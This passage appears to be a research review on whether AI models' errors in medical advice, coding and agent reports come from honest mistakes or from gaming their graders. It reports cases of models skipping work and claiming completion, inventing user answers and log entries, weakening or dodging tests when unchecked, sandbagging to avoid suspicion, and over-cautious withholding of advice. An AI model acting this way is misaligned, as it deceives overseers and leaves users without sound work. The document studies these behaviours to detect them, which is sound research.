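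The grading probably raised the number of omissions too. Wu and colleagues' LLM judge often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. When the researchers explicitly asked for complete advice, the general-purpose models scored higher, which suggests that some of them had misjudged how much the user wanted. The same request lowered the clinical search tools' scores.

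People who review AI advice can introduce omissions of their own. In a randomised experiment with 101 physicians, those who had access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those limited to conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them. If they had added all of the model's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the model's.

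One of the cases shows how a poorly chosen conclusion can look careful. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called another dose reasonable with precautions: drugs given beforehand, a slower infusion and frequent monitoring. GPT-5.5 gave the stronger answer, recommending that the next dose be cancelled and that she be referred urgently to an allergy specialist. Checking each of Gemini's precautions separately wouldn't reveal that the main recommendation was the problem.

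Models may also leave things out because they are cautious about a subject. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omission, scores the harm from missing information on a scale of 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 on ten "Golden Hour" scenarios but 1.8 on nine "Harm Reduction" scenarios. Claude Opus averaged 0.5 and 0.7 on the same groups. The difference for GPT-5.2 could reflect reluctance to discuss risky behaviour, though these scores alone can't establish that. A model that withholds advice for this reason may be applying its safety training too broadly, which is different from hiding bad news about its own work.

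### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can look for problems that tests miss by reviewing code as they would a colleague's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects for its *Research Update* (2025). The model's code passed the tests written by the projects' own developers 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use. It estimated that those four would need an average of 26 more minutes of work each, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a task.

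| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The passing attempts had about as many problems in the lower rows as the failing ones. This suggests that the agent didn't pass the tests by neglecting everything else, although four attempts are too few to rule out a difference. The agent also never saw the tests, so it could hardly have tailored its code to them. Earlier training may still have contributed to the problems, because a model rewarded for passing tests gets little practice at writing documentation.

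METR (2026) found that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for problems from the benchmark, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR's estimate adjusts for this strictness by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

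Some rejected changes had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the original problem. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer could have revised the work after this feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do.

The evidence for displacement across model generations is mixed. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more changes passed the tests, but maintainers found more that passed without working properly. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Overall, test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' approval. This difference shrank to four points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. The newest model in the comparison dates from September 2025.

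Stricter tests can find some faults that ordinary tests miss. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that 39 agents produced 14,446 changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, but 2,682 of those changes (18.6%) failed a strengthened set.

They then had three Claude models review 90 changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to the researchers' corrected labels. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. The table shows the share of wrong changes each model accepted at low and high effort.

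| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all models and settings, including medium effort, the reviewers accepted 59% of the wrong changes and rejected 9% of the correct ones. By the stronger tests, about 17% of the Django changes that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. Review at these average rates would reduce that share to about 11%.

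Of the 55 supposedly wrong changes, 32 may be acceptable, because the stronger test may check something that the original request never asked for. Without these 32, Shen and colleagues could no longer show that high effort caught more wrong changes than low effort. The 18.6% figure therefore probably overstates how much faulty code gets through. It also doesn't measure how much of that code comes from gaming, because an agent that misunderstood the request would fail in the same way.

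### Reports on long and open-ended tasks

When an agent works for hours, its user often relies on the agent's own report of what it did. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, described problems with such reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. His account is based mostly on his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 often skipped parts and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, where failure would have been more obvious. In its report, it would list the completed work at length, sometimes with tick marks, and mention the gaps only briefly or not at all. Opus 4.6 was better but still had the problem.

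Review by a second AI system helped in simpler cases, but reviewers sometimes accepted a skipped part as a "documented limitation" or as future work. A run that involved cheating could look better to a reviewer than an honest run that had achieved more. Greenblatt thought models were improving faster at making work look good than at the work itself, especially where checking was hard.

Greenblatt used the models for unusually difficult tasks with little supervision, and expected fewer problems in ordinary programming. It was often unclear whether a fault came from a model's motives or its limited ability. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be much less of a problem within a year, on tasks as hard for the models of that time as these tasks were for the current ones.

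A broader sample of ordinary work suggests that serious cases are uncommon. In August 2026, researchers had a language model judge 8,600 real coding sessions, most from agents working with human users. They defined overselling as giving a reasonable user a better impression of the work than the evidence in the session supported. In the part of the sample that came from a public collection, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, and in a separate 1.9%, agents seriously weakened tests or reviews without permission.

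In one severe case, an agent used a broken tool to ask a user sixteen questions about a product's design. Every reply came back empty, but the agent wrote down a specific answer to each question and saved the answers as the user's decisions. A second program checked the severe cases for false alarms, but the judge could only find overselling that was visible in the session record. If an agent missed an important source and never mentioned it, the record might contain no sign of the omission.

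Research is harder to audit than code because experts may disagree about whether an argument is good. This matters when AI systems do AI safety research, since if they oversell their results, their methods could seem to make models safer without doing so.

A demonstration from August 2026 shows how this could happen even in a simple project. A developer gave models a spam filter's instructions and test messages, and asked them for new examples to add to the instructions. Copying in the test messages would raise the filter's score without making it better at spotting other spam. Qwen3-Coder copied test messages in 15 of 20 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11, and they disclosed it in only two of those 26 runs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied any. A developer can measure this problem by also scoring the filter on messages the model never saw, but a conceptual argument rarely has a second test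 like that.

### Whether the faults favour the author

A model that leaves things out by accident should omit both good and bad news about its work, while one that does so to win approval should omit mostly bad news, so looking at what is missing can help to tell the two apart.

Let f be the share of favourable facts that a model leaves out and u the share of unfavourable ones. If oversight affects both kinds equally, the share of the remaining unfavourable facts that the model leaves out because they are unfavourable is

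(u − f)/(1 − f).

Suppose a model writing a set of reports left out 90 of the 900 favourable facts it could have mentioned and 28 of the 100 unfavourable ones. Then f is 0.10, u is 0.28 and the formula gives 0.20. Oversight would explain about 10 of the 28 missing unfavourable facts, and the other 18 are evidence of gaming. Those 18 are only 15% of all 118 omissions, so an auditor who attributed every omission to gaming would greatly overestimate it.

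The calculation fails if bad news is harder to notice, for example because a failed test is recorded in the middle of a long log. A better comparison keeps the fact the same and changes only whether it reflects badly on the model. The email assistant experiment came close to this, because the recommendation the assistant could hide was about replacing either the assistant itself or another program.

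This test applies to few errors in medical notes, because most facts about a patient don't reflect well or badly on the scribe. Anderson and colleagues sorted errors by type and potential harm, not by whether they made the note look better. The invented telephone examinations make a note look more complete, but a model might also produce them because ordinary notes usually describe an examination. The missing documentation that METR found saves an agent effort, but a reviewer can see that it is missing.

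The faults in agents' reports look more like the result of bias, but the audit of 8,600 sessions can't confirm it. The audit counted cases in which an agent made its work sound better than it was but not cases in which an agent made it sound worse, and both counts are needed to tell bias from carelessness. Most of Greenblatt's examples also favour the model, but that may be because users are more likely to remember work that turned out worse than promised.

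### Whether faults rise when review is weaker

An honest mistake should occur about as often whether or not anyone will check the model's work. If a fault becomes rarer when the model expects a check that would catch it, approval-seeking is probably part of the cause.

In a 2026 experiment, researchers asked the AI model DeepSeek v4 Pro to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. The model knew that the automatic test of speed and appearance was temporarily off. In 2 of 77 runs, it met the speed target by changing the charts, recognised that no test would catch this, and marked the work as ready.

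The researchers restarted one of these runs many times from just before that decision. When they added a message that the test was back on, the behaviour disappeared. A message that the test was still off had little or no effect, so a simple reminder about testing doesn't explain the change.

In another run, a heavy load on the computer made the speed measurements erratic. The model never measured a time below 150 milliseconds, but its rough estimates came out just under the target. It marked the work ready in 73 of 96 restarts. This time, announcing that the test was back on didn't help, and the model marked the work ready in 55 of 57 restarts. In its reasoning, the model often noted that it could fix the work if the test failed.

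Both faults favoured the model, but only the changed charts depended on whether a test would catch them. The optimistic speed estimates look more like biased judgement than an attempt to escape notice. They could still be approval gaming if training had rewarded optimistic reports often enough to make them a habit. Changing how one task is reviewed might not reveal such a habit.

Announcing a review can also lead a model to falsify what the reviewer will read. The same researchers had GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, search for a secret number using unreliable hints. It cheated in 42% of runs, usually by opening the file that contained the number. When they told it that a reviewer would read its log of guesses, it cheated in 48% of runs and invented log entries in more than half of those. Cheating fell sharply when they told it that the reviewer would read all its commands.

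### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A capable model may recognise an announced review as part of an experiment and behave accordingly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by changing a model's beliefs through training instead of stating them in its instructions. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

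They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents about a grader and about another authority, such as the model's users, who wanted the opposite. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. A second copy trained on documents with these preferences swapped. If R is how often a copy writes code the first way, the measure is

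R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't).

A positive result means the model tends to side with the grader. The documents have to mention both authorities because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume users shared it. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular authority. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified that authority.

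They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training meant to improve its abilities, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
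|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's dishonesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. This is strong evidence that most of its broken promises in this setting weren't simple mistakes. Across 14 coding tests with neutral style choices, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average as training continued.

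Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. Both copies of the early version also broke the promise less often after this extra training than before it, so the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general. o3 dates from 2025, and newer models that have had safety training may respond differently.

The experiment measured broken promises, not missing facts in finished reports, but the method could be adapted. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that reviewers compare each report with its sources, and another that reviewers check only the individual claims. If the second copy left out more unfavourable facts, that would be evidence that the model was gaming its grader. It would not show whether a penalty for false statements had caused the behaviour.

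### Whether the model's reasoning shows that it knew

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning sometimes shows that they know about a fault. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

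Comparing a model's reasoning with its report can show how often it hides a known fault. In experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, researchers gave the model a programming task, and it often bypassed a required check instead of fixing the errors. They then asked it whether the task was complete and correct. The model acknowledged a problem in its reasoning in 92% of cases, but in its answer in only 33%.

Reasoning that doesn't mention an intent to mislead or to please a grader proves much less than reasoning that does. DeepSeek v4 Pro invented benchmark results in 38 of 100 restarts of a run with erratic timings, and its reasoning showed no sign that it planned to mislead anyone. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned their grader in 30% to 32% of runs but acted to please it in 39% to 42%, so in at least some runs they acted to please it without mentioning it.

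Asking afterwards is not a reliable substitute. Greenblatt found that models usually admitted to unfinished work when asked whether they had followed all the instructions. They may have known about the gaps when they wrote their reports, or noticed them only when the question made them look again. The medical audits and METR's code reviews assessed the finished work, not the reasoning behind it, so they can't show whether the models knew what they had left out.
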